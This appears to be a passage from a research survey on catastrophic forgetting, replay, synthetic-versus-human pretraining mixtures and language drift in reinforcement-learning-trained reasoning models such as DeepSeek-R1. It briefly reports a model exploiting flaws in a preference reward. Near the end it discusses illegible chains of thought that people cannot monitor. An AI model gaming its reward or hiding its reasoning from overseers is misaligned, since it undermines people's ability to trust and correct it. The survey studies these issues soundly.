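*L*₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, *D* the number of distinct new tokens, *N* the number of parameters and *p* the share of pretraining text. The other letters are constants fitted separately to each kind of new text, so α and β are unrelated to the KL penalty. Forgetting grows with the amount of new text and shrinks with model size.

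The fitted constants give these increases in loss for 30 million new tokens:

| New text | 41 million parameters, no replay | 41 million, 1% replay | 1.27 billion, no replay | 1.27 billion, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Code | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

An increase of 1.82 cuts the typical probability of the right token to about a sixth of its former value, while an increase of 0.12 cuts it by only 11%. The mathematics problems come from a program that fills in templates, so they resemble a generated curriculum more than the other datasets do. They cause the most forgetting, but replay also helps most with them. For them *B* is 9,135, so a 1% share protects old knowledge as much as making the model 92 times larger.

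The constant *E*, between 0.05 and 0.06 in these examples, remains even when replay works well. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to fine-tuning at a higher learning rate than the one used at the end of pretraining, which undoes some of the final improvement. More human text can't remove this increase, because it would appear even if the model trained only on human text.

Replay hardly affected performance on the new text, and sometimes improved it a little when new text was scarce. One run with 1% replay performed best after about 1,800 updates, when it had used only 600,000 tokens of pretraining text. In longer runs, repeating a small set of pretraining text many times made the model overfit to it and forget more of everything else.

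The right replay percentage also depends on how long the generated curriculum runs. If the formula still held for 30 billion tokens of mathematics problems, a thousand times more than the largest dataset in the experiments, the 1.27-billion-parameter model's loss would rise by 0.16 with 1% replay and by 0.09 with 5%. This extrapolation is too large to trust, but it shows why 1% isn't the right amount for every run.

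*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* offers a theoretical result that helps explain what such a small share can protect. In a simplified setting where no prompt indicates which behaviour is wanted, supervised training on new examples alone favours a model that never shows the old behaviour, even if the model could represent both. Replay changes this only if old examples enter the training data. If they make up 1% of the data, training favours a model that shows the old behaviour 1% of the time.

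Real text does provide such cues, so a 1% share can be enough to preserve a model's English when it writes documents, though not necessarily when it writes worked solutions.

### Replay that improves the new task

Developers usually replay old data to protect old abilities. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also help a model learn the new task. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target domain. In the comparison runs, all the target data came at the end, without replay. Other runs mixed web text into that final stage and shortened the first stage by the same amount.

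Kotha and Liang estimated that, to reach the same loss as fine-tuning with replay, ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. Code differed most from the web text and tolerated the least replay.

The benefit of replay depended on how new the task was. When 75% of the code had already appeared during the first stage, replay did not help and sometimes did harm.

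In Llama models with 8 billion parameters, replaying general instruction data raised accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5%, from a starting score of 32.9%. Language models wrote much of that instruction data, so the result isn't evidence that human text in particular helps. A second experiment with these models used general web text while teaching Basque, and accuracy on Basque questions rose by up to 2%.

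Kotha and Liang suggest two explanations: replay slightly reduces instability in the first few updates, and it makes the model less likely to overfit a small dataset. The second applies less to self-play, where the generator can always write more problems. It could still matter if the generator keeps repeating a template, as R-Zero's did with polynomials, or if a strict data gate lets few new problems through.

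### Replay compared with a KL penalty

Human text can correct errors that a frozen model would preserve. OpenAI compared adding a pretraining term, weighted by γ, with increasing the penalty for diverging from a frozen model, weighted by β. For some values of γ, the pretraining term reversed the declines on SQuADv2 and DROP while barely lowering the reward. Raising β lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored either score. Using the original GPT-3 as the frozen model gave similar results.

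That penalty applied to the learner's responses to requests. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a KL penalty on replayed text, which discourages the learner from changing its predictions on old documents. The researchers pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and then fine-tuned it on mathematical text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and ordinary next-token replay led to only slightly more.

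The gap was much larger when the researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta hasn't released the model's pretraining data, so the researchers replayed text from the collection used for another model, OLMo 3. Next-token training on this substitute text made the model forget more than it did with no replay, measured by its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting.

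They suggest that the substitute text was a new distribution for the model, so learning to predict it added to the disruption. The penalty only discouraged changes to the model's predictions. Noise may also have contributed, because next-token training counts only the actual token as correct, while the penalty compares the probabilities of all possible tokens.

This result complicates the proposal to return to human text. Fresh documents can teach a model current usage, but this new learning may displace something else. A developer who mainly wants to preserve old abilities would do better with the original pretraining text, or with a KL penalty on the substitute text. Kotha and Liang also used substitute web text with a Llama model and improved its Basque score, but that score measures performance on the new task rather than what the model forgot.

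### What replay leaves unprotected

Replay can't preserve everything if the model lacks the capacity for both old and new material. *Forgetting in Language Models* tests this with networks of 6 million parameters that learned English and then Spanish. A network trained on 20 tokens per parameter before the switch learned Spanish without losing English, while one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A KL penalty on old text could adjust the balance between the two languages but couldn't remove the trade-off.

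The two networks behave much like the toy models in the argument for premise 3, which have two weights and one weight respectively. Larger models also forgot less, as that premise predicts, although replay reduced forgetting more than size did. The limit matters in practice because developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

Average loss can also hide uneven forgetting across sources. *Replay on Demand* (2026) compares forgetting across the sources in a pretraining collection. Mixing in a fixed share of replayed text reduced forgetting overall, but the sources forgotten most without replay were generally still the most forgotten with it. The paper's method concentrates replay on those sources.

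Atreya and colleagues also adjust which examples return, using a schedule borrowed from flashcard software. A passage that the model predicts fairly well comes back after 1 step, then after gaps of 6, 15 and 38 steps, while one with high perplexity comes back at the next step. The small model scored 49.0% on old Wikipedia questions with this schedule and 25.2% with random replay. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 50.2% before training, 51.6% after training with the schedule and 46.2% after training with random replay. The questions came from the same collection of passages that the model replayed, which favours replay of every kind.

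Models can also lose new skills when they are trained further. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a reasoning model that had trained repeatedly on the same solutions. In one stress test, further training on answers alone lowered its score by 72.9 percentage points. Mixing in a little of the earlier reasoning data reduced the drop to 39.6 points. The score of a model that had seen each solution only once did not drop, even without replay.

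A block of human text is also further training, so it could damage skills learned from generated problems in the same way. A developer who alternates between the two may need to mix some generated problems into the human blocks, especially if the curriculum repeats itself. The experiment doesn't test training on ordinary prose, which may be less disruptive than training on bare answers.

### Whether reinforcement learning needs less replay

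Most of these replay experiments use supervised fine-tuning, but a learner in self-play usually trains on its own attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues found much less forgetting under reinforcement learning and compared four training methods on science questions to find out why. Two of the methods trained the model on its own attempts, and the other two used answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own attempts preserved more of its old abilities, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

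Suppose a model answers a problem wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in plain English 30%, and correctly in shorthand 10%. Discarding the wrong answers leaves plain English at 75% and shorthand at 25%, so the ratio stays at three to one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the original model by KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's shorthand would instead push the share of shorthand toward 100%.

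In another test, supervised fine-tuning on the output of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than the reinforcement learning had. Shenfeld and colleagues examined several possible causes of forgetting and found that the size of the weight changes predicted it poorly.

A short run of reinforcement learning may therefore need less replay than supervised fine-tuning, perhaps none. But Shenfeld and colleagues' main experiments don't include replay, so they don't show how much less. The experiments also used models of moderate size, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that the behaviour of the largest models is unknown. InstructGPT is a counterexample to any general rule, because it lost reading ability under reinforcement learning even with a KL penalty. Its reward came from a learned model of human preferences, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' reward depended on whether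 answers were right or wrong, which may explain part of the difference.

A model can also lose skills within the task that reinforcement learning is training it on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* reports runs in which the model solved more problems on a single attempt, but fewer when given 128 attempts at each. It had become more reliable on some problems and stopped solving others that it used to solve occasionally. On cryptarithms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits, this left some problems with no successful attempts to learn from. Replaying the model's own earlier successes made some of these problems solvable again. Ordinary human prose would be a poor substitute because it rarely contains solutions to these puzzles.

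### Periodic blocks or constant mixing

Replay in blocks is an old method. *MSSR* (2026) describes early systems that inserted replay batches at equal intervals, which adds little overhead but doesn't account for how fast the model is forgetting. Direct comparisons with constant mixing are rarer. The closest is in *FOREVER* (2026), where Feng, Wang and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on sequences of language tasks and stored 2% of the examples from each.

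Mixed replay and replay at fixed intervals gave nearly the same results. Their average scores after the last task differed by at most 0.7 points on each of three benchmarks, and neither scored higher on all three. On the hardest benchmark they scored 34.6 and 34.7, compared with 8.2 without replay. The replayed blocks contained examples from earlier tasks, not pretraining documents, so the result is only weak evidence of how blocks of general prose would compare.

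The timing of the blocks mattered more. Feng and colleagues kept the amount of replay constant and changed only the gaps between blocks:

| Gaps between replay blocks | Average score at the end | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| Equal | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| Shrinking | 37.2 | −7.8 |

The gaps between replays were measured by how far the weights had moved, not by the number of updates. Growing gaps worked best because forgetting was fastest at the start of a new task. Over 300 updates, about 60% of the rise in loss on earlier tasks came in the first 120. In a separate comparison, waiting until the end of each task to replay gave an average score of 40.9, and scores on earlier tasks fell by 6.9 points.

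None of these experiments alternates reinforcement learning on generated problems with blocks of human prose. The closest test is still Lowe and colleagues' communication games, where the schedules that kept returning to human data also differed only slightly.

Steadily lengthening the gaps between blocks of human text may not suit a generated curriculum, because the generator keeps changing the problems and each change could start another period of rapid forgetting. A developer could instead check the loss on unseen human documents every few updates and start a block of human text whenever the loss rises by a set amount.

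## Pretraining experiments that mix synthetic and natural text

Replay during fine-tuning preserves the English a model already knows, and a small share of old text is often enough. In pretraining experiments, the model starts with no language, so it has to learn English and everything else from its training text. Researchers have pretrained well over a thousand models on different mixtures of human and model-written text. The mixtures that worked best had a far larger share of human text than the roughly 1% used in the replay experiments, as one would expect if learning a language takes more text than keeping it.

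### Four kinds of synthetic data

The experiments use four kinds of synthetic data:

- Rephrased text. A model rewrites an existing web page, for example in the style of Wikipedia.
- Question-and-answer text. A model turns a page into questions with answers.
- Generated textbooks. A model writes new chapters from a few keywords or an outline.
- Abstract data. A simple program produces sequences that contain patterns but no words, such as the successive states of a grid of cells.

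In nearly all of these experiments, the generator doesn't adapt its data to what is hard for the model being trained, so they test the mixture of human and synthetic data, not the effect of a generated curriculum. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) mentions one exception, a 2025 method by Reyhane Askari-Hemmat and colleagues that aims synthetic data at the current gaps in a model's knowledge.

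### Synthetic shares from 0% to 100%

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their human text was an unfiltered sample of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. To make synthetic text, they had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite pages in clear, well-organised English, turn pages into questions and answers, or write textbook chapters from keywords in the archive. They trained each model on one of these kinds of text, mixed with web text in a fixed proportion, and measured its loss on human text from 15 sources.

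The main runs used data that was 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic. One set trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 billion to 200 billion tokens, and another trained models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. About 400 further runs, with up to 1 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, tested ten synthetic shares to find the best: 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% and 100%.

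| Synthetic text | On its own | Mixed with web text | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality rephrasing | No better than web text | Better than web text at 33% and 67% | About 30% at every scale |
| Questions and answers | No better than web text | Better than web text at 33% and 67% | About 50% in small runs, falling to 30% in larger ones |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse than web text | Better at 33% after about 20 billion tokens, worse at 67% | Often under 5% in small runs, rising with scale |

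With a large data budget, a model trained on one-third rephrased text needed only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens to reach the same loss as a model trained on web text alone. This speed-up corresponds to a small drop in loss, because loss falls slowly late in training. If each doubling of the data lowers the loss by 0.05, a tenfold speed-up corresponds to a drop of about 0.17, which makes the right token about 18% more probable.

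The 30% figure is also approximate. The search tried nothing between 20% and 50%, so the estimate must come from interpolation or from the main runs at 33%. However, *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) also got its best results with 30% synthetic data, in a much smaller experiment on BabyLM, a benchmark for models that learn from very little text.

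The comparison with raw web pages probably favours rephrasing. Kang and colleagues liken rephrasing to aggressive filtering, so part of the speed-up may come from removing clutter. A developer whose web text is already clean should expect a smaller gain.

These runs also test the theory of model collapse, though only for a single generation. Mixing in rephrased text did no harm at any scale tested, contrary to the prediction that even a small share of synthetic text stops a model from improving. Textbooks generated from keywords raised the loss in many runs, as the theory predicts. A rephrased page keeps most of what a person wrote, while the content of a generated textbook comes mainly from the model, so it can contain more consistent errors.

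### A model that expands its own documents

Mistral's model had learned from far more text than any of these learners, so some of the benefit may have been knowledge passed on from a better-read teacher. Yang and colleagues ruled this out in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, where the generator knows only the learner's own documents. The method has four steps:

1. Pretrain a model on a fixed collection of human documents.
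2. Find pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a research paper and a program that implements it.
3. Train the model to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
4. Give it documents from the collection, have it write new related ones, and train a fresh model on both.

The new documents go beyond paraphrase. The generator produced an essay on espresso machines and a promotional article from a forum thread about coffee houses in San Diego. The thread included a complaint that the staff at Café Lestat didn't know how to make excellent espresso, but the article described the staff as amazing.

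Yang and colleagues compared this with a baseline that repeated the human documents 20 times, using the same total number of training tokens. They also trained a reference model on 20 times as much distinct human text in the smaller run and about ten times as much in the larger ones. The last column shows how much of the reference model's question-answering advantage the synthetic documents recovered.

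| Model and training length | Distinct human text | Best synthetic share | Passes over human text | Advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens | 37.5% | 12.5 | 42% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion tokens | 12.5% | 17.5 | 48% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion tokens | 25% | 15 | 58% |

Zitong Yang's dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), presents the method as a way to rely less on human data, and repeats the finding that the best share of synthetic text doubled with the larger model. The paper attributes this to larger models having more capacity to use the extra information. But the trillion-token runs tried only 0%, 12.5% and 25%, so the larger model's optimum could be higher. An automated check found factual errors in 8.7% of the synthetic documents from the 3-billion-parameter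 run and 6.5% of those from the 6-billion-parameter run, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The larger model may instead have tolerated a bigger share because its synthetic documents were better.

### Mostly or wholly synthetic training

Some developers use much more synthetic text. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) reports a final mixture for phi-4 of 40% synthetic data, 15% rewritten web pages and 15% filtered web pages. The remaining 30% is code and selected material such as books and academic papers. Microsoft chose these shares with trial runs of 1 trillion tokens, which varied the first three sources and held the rest fixed. The trials therefore support a large synthetic share but don't test training without human text.

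Phi-4 also did the opposite of *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, which repeated human documents many times and never repeated synthetic ones. Phi-4 had about 1.3 trillion distinct tokens of filtered web text but only about 290 billion of synthetic data. By these figures, it trained on the synthetic data about 14 times and on the web text little more than once. According to Kang and colleagues, phi-4's developers argue that synthetic data helps reasoning most when the training budget is large and more web text adds little. They also acknowledge that it weakens the model's grounding in facts and raises the risk that the model will invent them.

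The French company Pleias trained two small models entirely on synthetic text. Its dataset, *SYNTH*, expands 50,000 important Wikipedia articles into problems with worked solutions, creative writing and other exercises. One of the models, Baguettotron, has 321 million parameters, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

An outside test of SYNTH was less favourable. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from various datasets. SYNTH averaged 10.0 across 12 benchmarks, against 11.8 for a selection of educational web pages and 13.8 for DCLM, a well-filtered web collection. These short runs may not suit a dataset designed to train a small reasoning model from start to finish.

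The same study makes a better case for synthetic text. Most of its researchers also wrote Hugging Face's *The Synthetic Data Playbook* (2026). They had small models rewrite web pages in four formats, and compared training on the rewrites alone with a half-and-half mixture of rewrites and the educational pages:

| Format of the rewrites | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half web text |
|---|---|---|
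| Mathematics problem | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Table with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| List of questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorial | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The mixture scored highest in every format, but for mathematics problems the margin was 0.1 points, less than the usual difference between two runs. On this test, a model trained only on rewritten pages did as well as one trained on both rewritten and web pages, and better than one trained on DCLM. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of rewrites from 10% to 90%, every mixture beat DCLM, and scores peaked at 60% to 80%.

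Adding web text mainly restored performance on common-sense tests. Models trained only on rewrites did worse on tests such as HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Even the mixtures scored lower than DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA.

The quality of the human text matters in both halves of the mixture. When the synthetic half consisted of tutorials made from web pages, using low-quality pages for both halves gave a score of 9.6. Switching to educational pages raised the score to 13.6 when only the tutorials' source pages changed, and to 13.0 when only the plain web text changed. Good human text in either half made up for most of the effect of low-quality text in the other.

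Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, reports a stronger result for its own synthetic dataset, BeyondWeb. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on BeyondWeb outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from Cosmopedia, an older synthetic dataset. Cosmopedia is a weak baseline, however, and scored only 10.3 in the test by Niklaus and colleagues. The same researchers also tried two of BeyondWeb's rewriting prompts, which ask a model to continue a page or summarise it. Text from neither prompt beat DCLM, though the full BeyondWeb dataset involves more than those two prompts.

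The term "wholly synthetic" fits these datasets only loosely. The rewrites start from web pages, SYNTH starts from encyclopedia articles, and the generators were trained on human text. Training on such data replaces human sentences but keeps many human topics and facts. This is closer to SPICE, which draws its questions from documents, than to training with a generator that invents its own problems.

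### Why the best shares disagree

The best share of synthetic text is about 30% in one study, 12.5% to 37.5% in another and 60% to 80% in a third. The results may differ because the generators get their knowledge from different sources. Yang and colleagues note that studies with a strong outside teacher often find purely synthetic training the most efficient, but that the trained model's progress levels off near the teacher's ability. Their own generator can only rearrange what is already in the collection, so human text stays useful for longer.

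The teacher's knowledge can't fully explain the gain from rephrasing, though, because bigger teachers don't always produce better text. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced better training text than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse. Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit beyond 1 billion parameters for most prompts. Much of the gain seems to come from presenting the text in a new way.

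The studies also differ in what the synthetic text replaces. In the grid by Kang and colleagues it replaced fresh web pages, while in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* it replaced yet another pass over documents that the model had already read a dozen times. Qin and colleagues put a number on that difference. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and estimated how much new human text would have the same effect as repeating or paraphrasing old text. If the extra text is *r* times as long as the original, it is worth

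*R*(1 − e^(−*r*/*R*))

times the original in new text. *R* is the most that any amount of extra text can be worth, and it shrinks as the model or its supply of human text grows. Their fitted constants give these values for models with 20 tokens of human text per parameter:

| Model size | Extra text | Value of the first extra pass | Most it can ever be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | Repetition | 96% of new text | 14 times the original |
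| 30 million parameters | Paraphrases | 99% of new text | 35 times the original |
| 600 million parameters | Repetition | 88% of new text | 4 times the original |
| 600 million parameters | Paraphrases | 54% of new text | 0.7 times the original |

If we extend the formula to the smaller run by Yang and colleagues, 20 passes over the human text are worth about 5.3 times the original, and 12.5 passes are worth about 5.1 times. Giving up the last few passes therefore lost almost nothing, so the synthetic documents didn't have to be very good to improve on them.

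Qin and colleagues also extend the formula to larger models and conclude that paraphrasing stops working at 7 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of any model they trained. This conclusion fits poorly with the study by Niklaus and colleagues, where models with 6.2 billion parameters still benefited from rewrites after a short training run. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) is designed to separate these factors. It tests every combination of six shares of rewritten text and eight limits on repetition at each model size, for a total of 192 runs.

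The choice of test also matters. Kang and colleagues measured loss on human text, which rises whenever a model predicts human writing less accurately. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which consist of questions about a passage, and they warn that training on text in a similar format may help partly by familiarising the model with the test. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on the reading test SQuAD v2 by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to an average over 12 benchmarks.

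However, training on more human text doesn't always lower the loss. In the 200-billion-token runs of *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, loss on two collections of human text kept falling as the synthetic share rose to 50%, the largest tried, but most of the question-answering scores peaked at 37.5%.

All these studies keep the proportions of synthetic and natural text constant throughout training, so they test mixing and not interleaving. For a developer who wants a self-trained model to keep its English, the ratios are at most a rough upper estimate of how much human text is needed.

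### Abstract data first, language second

Abstract data has no human source. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passes random characters through neural networks with random weights. Like the cellular automata in the experiments by Finzi and colleagues, these networks produce regularities that a model can learn.

A model trained only on this output predicted six simple test datasets better than chance, and larger models did better. It beat a Markov model, which guesses each character from the few before it, on only some of the datasets. Bloem then fine-tuned such models on real data, including language and code, and found that they learned faster and generalised better.

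In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on larger language models with more controls. Each training sequence shows successive states of a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. A tiny network with random weights sets each cell's next state from the three-by-three block around it, and the language model has to predict the grids that follow. Every sequence has its own rule, so the model must work it out from the earlier grids.

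The learner trained on 164 million tokens of these grids and then on ordinary human text. In the largest run, the human text came to 98 billion tokens, so the grids made up less than 0.2% of training. The researchers compared this with four alternatives: no first stage, or a first stage with the same number of tokens of nested brackets or of one of two kinds of web text.

The grids beat all four alternatives. Compared with no first stage, they lowered final perplexity by about 4% to 6% in the main runs, and the models reached a given loss 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. A 5% fall in perplexity corresponds to a fall of about 0.05 in loss. The grids still did 5% better when the other first stage used 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text, ten times as many as the grid stage used. Imitating only the general statistics of the trained weights didn't reproduce the benefit.

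Gains on reasoning tests were uneven. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of tasks, success within four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, did not improve significantly.

The 3-billion-parameter model kept its advantage throughout training on human text, so this training didn't erase what the model had learned from the grids. That is encouraging for the proposal to return to human text, and it supports premise 3, at least for skills that language also uses. The experiment can't test whether abstract practice damages language ability, because the model hadn't learned any language before it trained on the grids.

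Lee and colleagues found a hint that training on abstract problems can interfere with learning English. They reset different parts of the network before training it on human text. Most of the benefit of the earlier training came from the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. Keeping the trained weights of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, made the model worse at learning web text but made no difference for code.

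More difficult grids weren't always better. Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how far gzip could compress a sequence. Models later trained on web text gained most from sequences that stayed above 50% of their original size, while models later trained on code gained most at 30% to 40%. More data didn't always help either. With ten or more cell states, the gain peaked at a moderate number of tokens and then levelled off or shrank. The researchers hope eventually to pretrain entirely on such data and then add a small, carefully chosen body of human text, but the peak suggests they will need a better generator.

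### Loss of linguistic diversity

A model can score well on all these tests while its writing becomes more uniform. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024), Yanzhu Guo and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned language models on text from their predecessors and measured the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings in the output. Variety fell from one generation to the next, most of all in creative tasks. The newer pretraining studies are far larger, but they mostly measure variety in the training text, not in the model's output.

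Synthetic text can be as varied as human text by simple measures. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, near-duplicates made up 0.3% to 0.8% of the synthetic documents and 0.7% of the real ones. The synthetic documents came from a generator that had learned to imitate pairs of human documents, with no instructions about format.

Generators that follow instructions closely can be much more repetitive. Niklaus and colleagues asked two models of the same size to turn web pages into mathematics problems, and examined 1,000 outputs from each. All of Qwen3's outputs had a clearly separated problem and solution, but 115 began with identical text. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68% of its outputs, but its most common opening appeared just three times. Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites did better, averaging 16.6 across the four formats, compared with 14.5 for those trained on Qwen3's.

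The researchers credit the variety, but SmolLM2's fine-tuning had also included rewriting tasks. Across a wider set of generators, more rigid formatting correlated with lower scores, but only weakly (−0.29, or about 8% of the variation). A filter that checks for a complete, correctly formatted solution would still have selected Qwen3's problems over SmolLM2's.

Kang and colleagues counted individual tokens and found that synthetic text contained a slightly narrower range of them than web text. Tokens that were common in the tests but rare or missing in training, including some Danish and Turkish words, caused unusually high loss. Web text had the widest coverage and the token frequencies closest to those of the tests, yet models trained on mixtures with about 30% synthetic text had lower average loss. A developer who chooses a mixture by average loss may therefore not notice that some rare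 words have disappeared.

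## What large training runs show

Most developers can't afford to train a very large model twice, so reports on these models rarely include a controlled comparison. They can show that a particular kind of drift happens at scale, but seldom what caused it or how much human text would have prevented it.

### Drift without a generator

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The company rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using a few formatting tags, regardless of how the reasoning read. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

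DeepSeek used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) and, every 400 updates, replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. A penalty like this slows the model's drift from human text but does not limit how far it can eventually move.

Some changes in wording came only late in training. The word "wait" hardly occurred at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after 8,000. Many of the self-play experiments described earlier stopped after a few hundred updates, so they may have ended before changes like this could appear.

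DeepSeek trained R1-Zero mainly on mathematics exam and contest problems, programming competition problems, software bug reports and multiple-choice science questions, plus some program-generated logic puzzles. None of these came from a generator designed to make the model fail. As in the communication games, the reward alone was enough to cause language drift. The run can't show whether an adversarial generator would have made the drift worse.

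R1-Zero may have mixed two languages because nothing in its training favored keeping to one. Its base model had learned both from pretraining text, and the training questions were in both, so mixing them does not show that the model lost either. The mixing differs from the loss of rare words in studies of model collapse, and more English prose might not have fixed it.

### How DeepSeek made the reasoning readable

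DeepSeek then trained a second model, R1, in four stages:

1. R1-Zero solved thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these examples.
2. Reinforcement learning followed, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
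3. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 new worked solutions. DeepSeek discarded wrong answers and any reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set.
4. A final 1,700 updates of reinforcement learning included rewards for helpful and harmless responses. DeepSeek used general requests and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 updates, because longer training on them led the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

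R1 is the closest large-scale example of interleaving, because its developers alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on readable text. That text was mostly edited worked solutions, so it directly trained the kind of writing that had drifted, which ordinary documents would not do. The third stage resembles Lu and colleagues' seeded iterated learning, because the next model learns from the drifted model's output without inheriting its weights.

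The language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, and it is added to the reward for a right answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, the total is 1.8 when a fifth of the words in the reasoning are in the wrong language and 2 when none are. A wrong answer with reasoning entirely in the target language scores 1. The reward does not prevent the model from reasoning in an obscure shorthand made of English words.

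DeepSeek tested this reward in a controlled comparison on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model drifted steadily toward mixed language during reinforcement learning, even though it had first trained on the same readable examples as R1. With the small reward applied throughout, its language use stayed stable, its mathematics scores were about the same and its coding scores were slightly lower.

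The full R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly above R1-Zero, so it was no worse at contest mathematics after the changes that made its output more readable. But R1 also had more training of several kinds, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of those changes.

### Whether unreadable reasoning helps

A later paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, suggested that the problem persisted after the repairs. (A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) According to *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, the paper used GPT-4o to score how illegible the reasoning of R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ-32B was on difficult science questions. All three often scored high for illegibility, and some of R1's reasoning was gibberish that mixed fragments of several languages.

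The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, using the same questions and grader but a different company's servers:

| Measurement | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning that scored 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Wrong answers fell from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible. The first host's setup had probably damaged the model's output, and the original paper's author agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated the results. Most of R1's apparent gibberish therefore isn't evidence of drift during training.

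The rerun also shows that R1 did better when its reasoning was readable. But the original author pointed out that illegible reasoning could still be better than none. If a model could use text that people can't monitor, that would matter for safety.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* did reproduce the results for QwQ. In the original paper, cutting off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible lowered its accuracy, which suggested that the model needed the illegible part. But the cut also removes everything after that point, including any readable reasoning.

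Much of QwQ's "illegible" text also made sense. The model often switches to Chinese, and GPT-4o-mini judged almost all of a random sample of the non-English passages coherent in context. Reasoning with at least 100 Chinese characters was still much more likely to get a high illegibility score. So was reasoning full of phrases such as "wait" and "maybe I", which a reader can follow easily. Grading models also disagreed considerably about the same text. Scores like these can help people choose which passages to read, but they aren't enough on their own to measure language drift.

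*ReFIne* (2025) uses QwQ-32B to pick which of two pieces of reasoning about the same problem is easier to follow. The prompt lists the plan, the links between sentences, repetition, undefined terms and overall organisation as criteria, and excludes mathematical correctness. This suits a comparison between two training methods, but the chosen reasoning may still be hard for a person to read.

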